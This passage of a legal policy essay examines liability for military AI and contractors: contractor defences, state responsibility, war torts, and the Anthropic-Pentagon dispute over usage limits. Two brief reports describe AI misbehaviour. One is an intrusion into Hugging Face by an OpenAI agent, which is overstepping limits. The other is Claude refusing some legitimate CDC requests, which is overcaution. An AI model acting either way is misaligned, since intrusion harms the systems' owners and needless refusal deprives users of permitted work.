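2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The defence generally fails if the government bought a stock model or if its specifications did not cover the defective feature. In the Court's example, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much cooling it needs, so the manufacturer can meet that requirement and still include any safety feature state law requires.

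Suppose an army orders a model that finds tanks in drone video. The contract allows it to mistake no more than 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. The supplier chooses training data that include almost no buses at dusk. The acceptance test uses 10,000 images of civilian vehicles, of which 20 show a bus at dusk. The model gets all 20 wrong and the other 9,980 right, so its error rate is 0.2 per cent and it passes. A month later it labels a bus as a tank, an officer relies on the label, and the passengers die.

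The supplier would probably fail the first condition. The army specified a result and left the training data to the supplier, much as the buyer of the air conditioner specified only the cooling. The supplier's defense would be weaker still if it sold the same general-purpose model to many customers, because the model would then resemble a stock product. But if the army had supplied the images itself, or had refused to pay for more pictures taken at dusk, the gap in the data would be more like the helicopter's hatch.

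The case is hardest when officials signed a test report that gave only the overall error rate. The supplier would argue that the officials had approved the model's accuracy. But as Alito put it, quoting *Boyle*, the defence exists because a dangerous feature may reflect "a significant policy judgment by Government officials". Nobody in this example made a judgement about buses, so the victims' families should have the better argument.

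The supplier is in a stronger position on the second condition, since a model that misidentifies every bus at dusk can still conform to the contract. This would change if engineers had updated the model after the test, because the version in use when the weapon fired might not be the one that passed.

The third condition covers only the dangers that a supplier knew about. The defence would fail if an engineer had reported the model's problem at dusk and the company had kept the report to itself. A company that never tested its model on buses had nothing to disclose, which gives suppliers some reason not to test. But an untested model would still lose the company the defence if the specifications were vague, and the failure to test may be the negligence that the families allege.

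Boyle died in a training exercise, but a targeting model's victims would die in combat, so the supplier would also claim the battlefield shield. A 1992 appeals court ruling could help it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the families sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's air-defence system. The court dismissed both sets of claims, holding that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care in combat to the people the military directs its force against.

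A court would now have to read that decision alongside *Hencely*. Thomas accepted that a suit might conflict with federal interests if the act it challenged "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". The military ordered the strike on the bus, but the company chose the training images. The company would answer that its images harmed nobody until an officer gave the order. That argument is serious if the product is a decision-support system. It may be somewhat weaker if the product is an autonomous weapon, because no officer reviewed the target. But an officer still decided to launch the weapon, and a court could treat that as the decision that mattered.

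### When supplier staff change the model

*Hencely* fits better when the supplier's employees alter a system in the field, as the technician did by lowering a weapon's confidence threshold from 90 to 60 per cent. If the army's written instructions prohibited any change without an officer's approval, the company is in much the same position as Fluor, because it was working for the military in a war zone but departed from the military's instructions. The families could sue it for failing to supervise the technician, and the fact that the change happened during a war would not be enough to stop them.

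The case becomes harder if an officer had told the technician to make the weapon fire more readily. The company would say that the military had authorised the change, even if nobody mentioned a number. It might also argue that officers had accepted every earlier adjustment without question. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that one contractors' lawyer has recommended this approach to Fluor, which would try to show that the Army had "expressly or tacitly approved" its performance.

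Often the military would give no instruction. Alex Sarria, another lawyer whom Bloomberg Law interviewed, calls the new standard "unworkable" because the military asks contractors to support almost everything it does without always telling them how. But the air conditioner example suggests that a lack of instructions does not protect a supplier. A company that wants protection can ask the military for written approval before it changes the threshold.

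Hencely had an Army report that listed the rules Fluor had broken. The families of the people on the bus would need similar evidence, which would exist only if the army had written down who may change the model, kept a copy of each version, and recorded who changed what. Without those records, the families may be unable to show that anyone failed to follow an instruction.

### The obstacles for foreign victims

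Hencely was an American soldier, and the Army had investigated the attack because it happened on its own base. A family suing over a strike in Yemen or Somalia would start with much less information. They might not know that an AI system was involved, let alone which company supplied it.

Victims would also face an argument about which law applies. Under South Carolina's usual rule, a court applies the law of the place where the injury happened. For Hencely that could mean Afghan law as it stood in 2016, although both sides had relied on South Carolina's. Alito noted that the Afghan civil code deals with causation in a single sentence. Thomas was less worried, because American courts have long decided cases under foreign law. Foreign law need not be worse for victims, but they would have to pay experts to explain it.

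Secrecy can end a case before trial. If the government persuades a judge that evidence is a state secret, neither side can use it, and the judge may dismiss a claim, even a good one, that cannot proceed fairly without it. In the CACI case, the government withheld interrogation plans, reports and the interrogators' names. The interrogators testified by telephone under pseudonyms, and CACI complained that the jury could not see their faces. The Fourth Circuit held in March that the trial had still been fair, partly because the conspiracy claim did not depend on who had questioned whom.

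A claim about a defective model would depend much more on the secret material. The families would need the training data, the test results, and a record of what the officer saw on the screen. The government may classify all of these, and the supplier may call some of them trade secrets.

The families would need this evidence because they must also prove causation. The prisoners could point to an agreement to abuse them, which made each participant responsible for all of the abuse. A careless supplier and a careless officer have made no such agreement, so the families would have to show that the strike would not have happened if the model had been properly trained. The supplier could reply that the officer had already decided to attack, or that an informant had identified the bus as a military vehicle. Engineers could help by running the same video through the original model and a corrected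 one, but only if somebody had saved both the video and the original model.

Few families could afford such a case. The three Iraqis had a non-profit organisation and two law firms behind them, and after 18 years, two trials and six appeals they had won no damages. Most plaintiffs who recovered anything under the Alien Tort Statute did so by settling. Barrett's opinion cites research that found some settlements ran to millions of dollars, and another Abu Ghraib case settled in 2012, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights. Companies settle because they fear losing, so *Cisco* took away victims' bargaining power as well as their chance of a verdict.

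### Does liability make companies more careful?

*Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, argues that the threat of such suits has probably influenced how companies behave, and that *Cisco* removes a possible deterrent. That is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can count the abuses a company prevented. The CACI case offers some support. The company chose whom to hire and how to respond to the reports from Iraq. It could have made both decisions better at little cost, and managers who expected to pay $42 million might have done so.

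An AI supplier has even more control over safety before its product reaches a war. It can collect more images of buses, test the model at dusk and require two people to approve each change. The possibility of being sued for damages gives it a reason to pay for these precautions. David Panzer, a lawyer for government contractors, told Bloomberg Law that companies without immunity, insurance or a promise of indemnity would have to raise their prices to cover the risk. Including the risk in the price may be useful, because a supplier with a safer model should be able to charge less. If the government promises to cover the supplier's losses, taxpayers pay for them and the supplier has less reason to be careful.

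Alito argued against liability, warning that a contractor in a war zone might weigh a commander's orders against what a jury could say years later. Fluor had said it would blame the Army at trial, so its lawyers might demand secret documents and question commanders about their decisions. Under South Carolina law, Fluor might also have to pay all of Hencely's compensation even if the Army shared the blame, because he cannot sue the Army.

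These concerns also apply to AI. A supplier's most obvious defence is that an officer misused the model, so a trial would examine the officer's conduct. A supplier that feared suits over buses mistaken for tanks might make its model so cautious that it missed real tanks, and soldiers could die. But those soldiers' families could sue too, as Hencely did, so liability also gives the supplier a reason to avoid excessive caution.

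Alito's objection is weakest when a supplier's staff have disobeyed the military. A suit over the unauthorised threshold would support the commander's authority, since it would punish the company for ignoring the commander's rules. The Pentagon itself told contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's immunity to shield them from responsibility for their own actions. The objection is much stronger when officers and engineers have chosen a threshold together, because a jury could hardly judge the engineers without also judging the officers.

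Congress could decide for itself when contractors can be sued. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it could restore their broad protection from lawsuits, or limit protection to contractors who were following specific commands. Congress has already protected the companies that carried out the government's atomic weapons tests by directing claims against them to the government. The same arrangement for AI suppliers would keep juries from second-guessing engineers who did what the military asked. It would help victims only if Congress also waived the government's immunity for combat, since otherwise they could sue neither the supplier nor the government.

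## When must a state answer for force it has delegated?

International law can hold a state responsible even if no individual committed a crime and no national court will hear the victims. The main rules are in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely accept that they reflect customary law, which binds all states. A state is responsible for conduct that is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the conduct and make full reparation, which can include compensation. The articles do not require a guilty mind, although a particular obligation may.

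A state does not normally answer for what private people do. Three of the articles decide most cases about delegated force:

- Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as its army and police. It also covers a body that is an organ in practice, whatever national law calls it.
- Article 5 covers a private body that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while it is doing so.
- Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

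Article 8 has the strictest test. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts. That would have required "effective control", meaning that the United States directed or enforced the abuses themselves. In a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia, the Court added that a claimant must show this control for each operation in which violations occurred.

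### A company the state admits to hiring

CACI's interrogators at Abu Ghraib were not members of the US armed forces, so article 5 fits them better than article 4. Freeman and Ghahremani (2025), in *Symposium on PMSCs*, point out that the Commission's own example is a security firm that a state hires to run a prison. Questioning an army's prisoners is at least as governmental as guarding them. Blackwater's case is less certain because companies also guard private clients, but its men were protecting diplomats in a war zone under a government contract.

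The choice of article matters when a contractor disobeys. Under article 7, a state answers for its organs, and for anyone exercising its governmental authority, even if they exceeded their powers or ignored instructions. The leader of the team at Nisour Square had disregarded an order before the shooting. That disobedience would not excuse the United States if article 5 applied, but if only article 8 applied, American officials could argue that they had neither ordered nor controlled what happened in the square.

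### Wagner

It is much harder to hold a state legally responsible for fighters it hires in secret. In the Lieber Institute's *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (2023), Jenny Maddocks tested President Putin's admission against each rule for attributing Wagner's conduct to Russia. A group counts as a state organ in practice only if it depends completely on the state and is under its strict control. But Wagner also earned money from Prigozhin's businesses and from foreign governments, including a reported $10 million a month from Mali, and it had just mutinied. A court could more easily find that Wagner's force in Ukraine was a Russian organ than that its forces in Africa were.

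Russia can argue that article 5 does not apply to Wagner, because Russian law prohibits private military companies and so never empowered Wagner to do anything. Maddocks would change the rule to count informal authorisation, since otherwise a state can benefit from ignoring its own ban. Putin's funding of Wagner does little to establish Russia's responsibility under article 8. To attribute killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha to Russia through Wagner, Ukraine would have to show that Russian officials commanded the company's fighters there at the time.

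The Yugoslavia tribunal used a looser test, which asks whether a state had "overall control" of an armed group. A state can have this control by helping to organise and coordinate the group as well as paying for it. A Dutch court applied the test to the separatists in eastern Ukraine in 2022, when it ruled on the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, according to *Revisiting Plausible Deniability* (van der Lugt, 2025). But the International Court of Justice has rejected the test for state responsibility. In July 2025, eleven years after the conflict began, the European Court of Human Rights held on a different basis that the separatists had acted as Russia's de facto organs, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). A court can therefore hold a state responsible despite its denials if the group depended heavily enough on the state.

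It may be easier to hold Mali responsible than Russia for Wagner's acts in Mali, because Mali hired the company and fought alongside its men. Freeman and Ghahremani describe a reported incident in 2023 in which Wagner fighters were about to execute around thirty men at Diallassagou, against the instructions of Malian officers, until the defence minister stopped them. They treat the incident as evidence that Mali had effective control over Wagner, but the fighters' disregard for the officers on the spot also suggests the opposite. A court would have to examine each operation separately.

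Africa Corps, Wagner's successor, is part of Russia's Defence Ministry, so there is a strong case for attributing its conduct to Russia under article 4. In July 2026 more than 100 of its fighters, with several Malian soldiers, entered the village of Bombori and killed nine civilians, four of them children, according to Human Rights Watch's *Africa* (2026). Article 47 allows both states to be responsible for the same act. Russia's defence would be article 6, under which a state that lends an organ to another state does not answer for what that organ does. But article 6 applies only if the borrower has exclusive direction and control, so Russia would have to show that Mali, rather than Moscow, was giving the orders.

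### An army's own weapon

This difficulty does not arise when an army fires its own autonomous weapon. The army is a state organ, so the launch is the state's act. *War Torts* argues that the state that fields the weapon is responsible whether lawyers compare the weapon to a rifle or to a soldier. Pacholska, a legal scholar, likewise argues that military AI raises no unique issues in the law of state responsibility, even though it complicates individual guilt.

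A state is still responsible for what a weapon does when the weapon is unpredictable. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) argues that a state which deploys a system knowing that it works on probabilities accepts the risk that it will err. Two meanings of "control" can be confused here, since effective control is a state's command of people outside its own organs, while meaningful human control is a person's control over a weapon. If soldiers lose all control of a weapon after launch, their state still answers for having launched it.

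The supplier's role matters less here than it did in the criminal and civil cases. When a company technician lowers a weapon's confidence threshold and an army unit then fires it at a bus, the victims' government does not have to attribute the technician's conduct to anyone, because the army carried out the attack.

### Where attribution becomes hard again

If a company fires the weapon, attributing the force to the state raises the same problem as it does with human contractors. Suppose a government pays a firm to keep intruders out of a border strip, and the firm uses armed autonomous drones. Article 5 may apply if the government's law gave the firm that power. Otherwise the claimant must rely on article 8, and its effective control test is based on the assumption that somebody commanded each operation. Officials who approved the area, the hours and the definition of a target would be close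 to commanding the operations, but officials who paid for "border security" and asked no questions would not.

Machines could also make it easier for a state to deny responsibility. Witnesses and video helped to expose Wagner's men in Mali and Syria. An unmarked drone has no face or accent to recognize, though investigators may be able to trace its parts.

Cyber operations are harder still, because investigators have to find out who acted before they can apply any legal test. An AI agent can attack through rented computers in several countries, using a model that anyone can download. Even if investigators trace the attack to a criminal gang, they would need evidence that a government instructed the gang or controlled that particular attack. Sometimes no government is involved, and the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent was not an act of the United States merely because OpenAI is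 an American company. In 1949 the International Court of Justice recognised that states also have a separate duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of other states. That duty is limited when an operation is over in minutes, because the state may not know about it in time to act.

Coalitions raise another difficulty, because the knowledge that would show an attack to be a mistake may be divided between allies, as it can be between an engineer and an officer. Suppose one state supplies drone video, a second runs the model that labels a bus as a tank, and a third bombs it. The bombing is clearly the third state's act, but that state may say that it reasonably trusted an ally's label. The second state will say that it attacked nobody. Under article 16, it can be responsible for assisting a wrongful act, but only if it knew the circumstances that made the act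 wrongful.

### Why attribution is only half the case

A state can admit that an attack was its own and still deny that it broke any rule. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) treats breach as a separate question for this reason. The state that bombed the bus could argue that a part failed without warning, or that its officers honestly and reasonably believed the bus was a tank. The second defence can succeed even though everyone on the bus was a civilian, because whether an attack respected the duty of distinction depends on what the attackers knew at the time.

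The victims' government would do better to rely on the duty of precaution. West argues that a commander needs to know how well a system tells civilians from fighters, how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area, and how recent the system's data are. If available analysts would do the job better, the law forbids using the system. In the earlier acceptance-test example, the model got all 20 pictures of a bus at dusk wrong. An army that had those results but looked only at the overall error rate would struggle to show that it had taken feasible precautions. If no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, the army would have a good defence.

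West concludes that there is no accountability gap, partly because a state must answer even when no individual is guilty. This argument is persuasive about attribution but gives too little attention to breach. A state that took every feasible precaution and still destroyed a bus may have breached no obligation, and so may owe the passengers' families nothing.

Victims also depend on their own government to bring the claim. Treaties of 1907 and 1977 require states to pay compensation for violations of the laws of war, but *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* (Reisman, 2013) contrasts their procedure with human rights law, which lets injured people bring claims themselves. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, and only if both have consented. By 2016, 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, but China,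 France, Russia and the United States had not.

A determined government can still obtain compensation for victims, as Iran did after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the aircraft, and the crew authorised the shot despite data that contradicted the label. Iran took the United States to the Court, but the two governments settled in 1996, before any ruling on the merits. The United States paid $61.8 million for the victims' families, more than $200,000 for each person killed, and admitted no fault.

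### Paying without proof of guilt

Crootof proposed "war torts" to make such payments a legal duty. In the 2016 version, a war tort is a serious violation of IHL for which a state is responsible, even if no individual committed a war crime. States would be strictly liable for their autonomous weapons, so victims would not have to show that anyone had been careless. The state could defend itself by proving that a victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

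Strict liability also affects how often a state uses a weapon. Suppose a weapon wrongly kills one civilian per 1,000 launches even when everyone takes reasonable care, and compensation is $1 million. A careful state would pay nothing under a negligence rule, however often it fired, but under strict liability it would pay an expected $1,000 per launch ($1 million ÷ 1,000). This gives the state a reason to fire less often as well as more carefully.

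Under the 2016 proposal, a state might still not be liable for an honest mistake that violates no rule, because liability requires a "violation." A 2022 article by Crootof, also called *War Torts*, closes this gap by requiring states to pay for civilian harm whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. This makes the scheme far more useful to victims, though at much greater expense to states.

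A war torts regime would also need somewhere to hear claims. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) considers international tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds and national courts. The original article suggested that one country could start alone, and that the Alien Tort Statute might already allow some suits. The *Cisco* decision has since ruled out such suits, and foreign states can usually claim immunity in another country's courts anyway.

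The most serious objection is political. States have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage, and few have come into force. The governments with the most advanced autonomous weapons would expect to pay the most, and some of them already oppose a treaty on the weapons themselves. Crootof hopes that states will accept fault more easily if it doesn't imply a crime. The airliner settlement lends this some support, since the United States was willing to pay long before it would have accepted blame. But it paid in only one case, on terms it had negotiated.

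Strict liability may also create weak or distorted incentives. An expected cost of $1,000 is small beside the price of a guided missile, which can exceed $100,000. Taxpayers would pay the compensation, not the officers who chose the weapon. If strict liability covered only autonomous weapons, an army might switch to soldiers or ordinary bombs that killed more civilians but cost less in compensation. The 2022 version avoids this distortion by covering every weapon. Fuzaylova (2019), in *War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability*, prefers a narrower scheme that combines limited strict liability with an engineering standard for the weapons' design.

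Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, would rather reform criminal law. They reject strict liability and want judges to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that the people who use them can be held liable under command responsibility. This addresses the worry that rich states would simply pay compensation and carry on, but it is open to Spadaro's objection that a machine cannot commit the crime on which a commander's guilt depends. States could both punish reckless commanders and compensate families.

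### Condolence payments

Some armed forces already pay for civilian harm voluntarily. The American system was the most extensive, according to the 2010 study *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability*. The United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2001 and the spring of 2007. Congress's auditors reported in 2007 that commanders could normally offer up to $2,500 for a death. The airliner settlement was worth more than 80 times that amount per victim.

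These payments have an advantage over state responsibility, because a family can receive money even if the attack was lawful. They also require no trial and sometimes arrive within weeks. But the family has no right to them, and a payment is not an admission of legal liability. The defence legislation for 2020 allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on them. Under that legislation, the local commander must judge the recipient to be friendly to the United States, an enemy must not have caused the harm, and the claim must fall outside the Foreign Claims Act, a 1942 law that covers damage by American forces abroad but excludes combat.

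War torts would replace the commander's discretion over compensation with a claim that an outside body could enforce. In its report on 2020, the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed about 23 civilians that year. Payment was discretionary, and the Pentagon had paid their families nothing from the $3 million available for compensation.

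## Can contract terms control how force is used?

A contract can set limits on force before any harm occurs, while trials, lawsuits and compensation claims come afterward. A government can also write one without a new statute or treaty. In *Outsourcing War and Peace* (2011), Dickinson argues that governments should use contracts to pass public duties on to the companies they hire. These contracts should require training in human rights and the law of war, specify when guards may fire, and make the company report every shooting and open its records to auditors. They should also let the government end the contract over abuse as well as over late or poor work. Dickinson's model is the contracts American states sign with private prison companies, which often require the companies to train guards and meet constitutional standards.

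Dickinson's boldest proposal is to give third parties the right to enforce contracts. Usually, only those who sign a contract can enforce it. If the State Department's contract had named Iraqi civilians as beneficiaries of its rules on shooting, the family of a driver killed in violation of those rules could have sued the company for breach of contract. The family would not have needed the Alien Tort Statute, so the *Cisco* decision would not have stopped them. But companies would charge more to accept the risk of such lawsuits, and a government that dislikes juries examining its operations has little reason to offer these rights.

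### What went wrong with the Iraq contracts

Dickinson examined about sixty publicly available Iraq contracts and found that none had specific terms on human rights. CACI's contract was an extreme case, because the Army obtained the company's interrogators through an existing agreement for information technology services. The contract did not require formal training in military interrogation, and in 2004 the Army's inspector general found that 11 of 31 contract interrogators had none. Congress's auditors later found that CACI had helped draft the orders for its own work.

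Blackwater's terms were better. The State Department allowed the company's guards to use deadly force only against an imminent threat, and it required training and incident reports. But officials did not enforce these terms. In August 2007, weeks before the Nisour Square shooting, two State Department investigators went to Baghdad to review Blackwater's performance. According to documents the *New York Times* published in 2014, a Blackwater manager threatened to kill one of them, and the embassy sided with the company and told the investigators to leave.

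After the shooting, the department sent its own agents with Blackwater's convoys and put cameras in the vehicles. This was probably the most direct contract supervision anyone tried in Iraq, and it depended on having enough agents to accompany the convoys.

The department still could not dismiss Blackwater. It renewed the contract in April 2008, and Patrick Kennedy, the official responsible, said that without private guards "we would have to leave Iraq". Blackwater lost the work in May 2009, about twenty months after the shooting, because Iraq had refused it a licence. The company that replaced it hired many of the same guards.

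In 2011 the Commission on Wartime Contracting found that agencies across the government had too few people to plan contract work, check it or do it themselves, so they hired companies by default. It estimated that waste and fraud had consumed $31 billion to $60 billion of the $206 billion that agencies would spend on contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan by that autumn, or 15 to 29 per cent. Officials often failed to record bad performance, and they hesitated to bar a company they depended on. The Commission wanted agencies to weigh the risks of using a contractor at all, and to explain in writing any decision not to bar a company whose conduct had led them to consider it.

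### The rules that followed

Congress ordered the Pentagon to regulate armed contractors, and the first regulations appeared in 2009. Companies had to register their guards and weapons, train the guards in the rules on force, report shootings and cooperate with investigators. Since 2012 the Pentagon has also required security companies to comply with a management standard called PSC.1, and companies usually show compliance with a certificate from an outside auditor.

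The record of enforcement is poor. In October 2010 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported on more than 125 Pentagon security contracts in Afghanistan. It found that companies had used untrained and unvetted guards, and one had recruited through local warlords, although their contracts required better. Most of these failures came before the new regulations had much time to work. But in 2021, after more than a decade of regulation, Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon still could not readily identify all its security contracts or the people working under them, which it must do to enforce the contracts' terms.

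Contracts for private guards failed more often because clients lacked inspectors and alternative suppliers than because the clauses were poor. This is a reason to doubt that drafting better clauses will control military AI.

### A supplier that tried to restrain the state

In Iraq, companies were supposed to obey limits written by the government, but in 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to hold the government to limits that Anthropic had set. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, mostly through other contractors' platforms. The terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those exclusions were in force, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S.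 District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made the request general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The deadline was 180 days, according to Gates (2026) in *Legal Report*. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

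On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, since the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation under two laws on 3 March.

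Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

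In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she could not see how openly insisting on a contract term amounted to that. Officials had never documented a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the ultimatum. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to the company that "we are very close here". The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

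Even so, Michael said on 3 September that Anthropic was still designated. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That designation was made under a 2018 law, which is broader because it covers the risk that anybody might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas held that no bad motive is necessary, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

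On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three earlier panels that sided with the executive. At the end of November, one designation had been struck down and the other was still in force, which was enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

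The Pentagon had also moved most of its classified work off Claude. In September Michael put the share at about 90 per cent, said that Maven had switched months earlier, and called relying on a single model a mistake (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Commission had made much the same criticism of wartime contracting. Yet the Pentagon took about six months to replace Claude for most of this work, far less time than the State Department needed to stop using Blackwater. A model inside another company's platform may be easier to replace than a thousand guards. Palantir, which supplies the platform, would probably be much harder to replace.

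### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement contained two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force", even when a weapon is autonomous. He also promised technical safeguards. Gates writes that Altman spent the weekend revising the deal after heavy criticism.

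These principles sound close to Anthropic's exclusions, but the second, a promise of human responsibility, is weaker. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon can be responsible for the launch even if nobody approves the target, so the promise might allow a weapon that Anthropic's wording would rule out. Altman also said that the Pentagon already "reflects them in law and policy". The effect of the agreement therefore depends on its exact wording. If it only repeats current policy, the Pentagon may be able to loosen the restriction by rewriting the policy. If it fixes today's rules as a minimum, OpenAI has won more than its critics acknowledge.

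Vincent reports that Maven's users have also tried Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Under the January memorandum, a contract for Grok should contain the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, so Anthropic's exclusions appear to have been unusual.

Under that clause, IHL, American surveillance law and the Pentagon's own directives still apply, but the Pentagon's lawyers decide, usually in secret, what is lawful. The contract can still govern price, delivery and performance, but it no longer adds any limit of its own on the use of force.

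### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If every supplier could prohibit some uses of its products, military policy would depend partly on which companies had won which contracts. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier staying inside critical systems while keeping control over lawful uses of them.

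That worry had some basis. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to an exclusion. An officer under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

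Anthropic's best argument is technical. On 15 January its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A product can be unfit for a lawful use. A crane's manufacturer can state how much it can lift without claiming control of the building site. The supplier has seen more of the model's failures than any buyer, and a contract that forbids it to act on them wastes that knowledge. The record of contractors also supports this argument, because CACI doubted its interrogators' qualifications and sent them to Iraq anyway.

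The technical argument supports the exclusion on choosing targets better than the one on surveillance. If Claude cannot reliably choose targets, the exclusion should last until tests show that it can, and the Pentagon could reasonably ask who will run those tests and what result would be good enough. The surveillance exclusion rests only partly on reliability. Anthropic feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing law. Congress ought to decide how the law should address this. Until it does, a company can decline to take part without deciding the matter for everyone.

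Both arguments allow for a compromise in which the government buys from another company. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Lin held that the Pentagon was free to switch, and Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit the same. The Pentagon answered that it had to act quickly and that Claude might return through a subcontractor. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" without examining every use of Claude.

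The punishment was also out of proportion to the contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the full set of measures in Lin's case would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. After Nisour Square, the government was very reluctant to replace a company whose guards had killed civilians, yet it tried to cut Anthropic off from the whole defence industry over two clauses. This is probably less because of how serious the conduct was than because of whether other suppliers were available.

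Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, wrote that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. A supplier could avoid being treated as a risk by writing limits it will never enforce, but those limits would be worthless. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling makes all such terms uncertain. But the majority was dealing with a refusal to accept "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", so a supplier with a restriction that matters less to the Department may have little to fear.

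### Enforcing terms in secret

If the Pentagon had kept Anthropic's exclusions and an officer had then used Claude to choose targets for drones without human review, Anthropic would almost certainly not have known. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. A safeguard in the military version scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

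The one known occasion when Anthropic asked about a military use shows how hard it is for a supplier to monitor its customer. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the inquiry as a reason to distrust the company, although asking the same kind of question about Blackwater would have been part of a State Department inspector's job.

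A supplier could instead build the limit into the model, where it applies without anyone monitoring use. But a built-in limit can also block legitimate work, and the Pentagon fears this will happen in battle. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

It would also be a crude way to exclude autonomous weapons. A request to rank the vehicles in a drone video looks the same whether an analyst will study the ranking for an hour or a weapon will fire at the first entry. The model cannot enforce a rule about human review without reliable information about how its answers are used, and the military controls that information.

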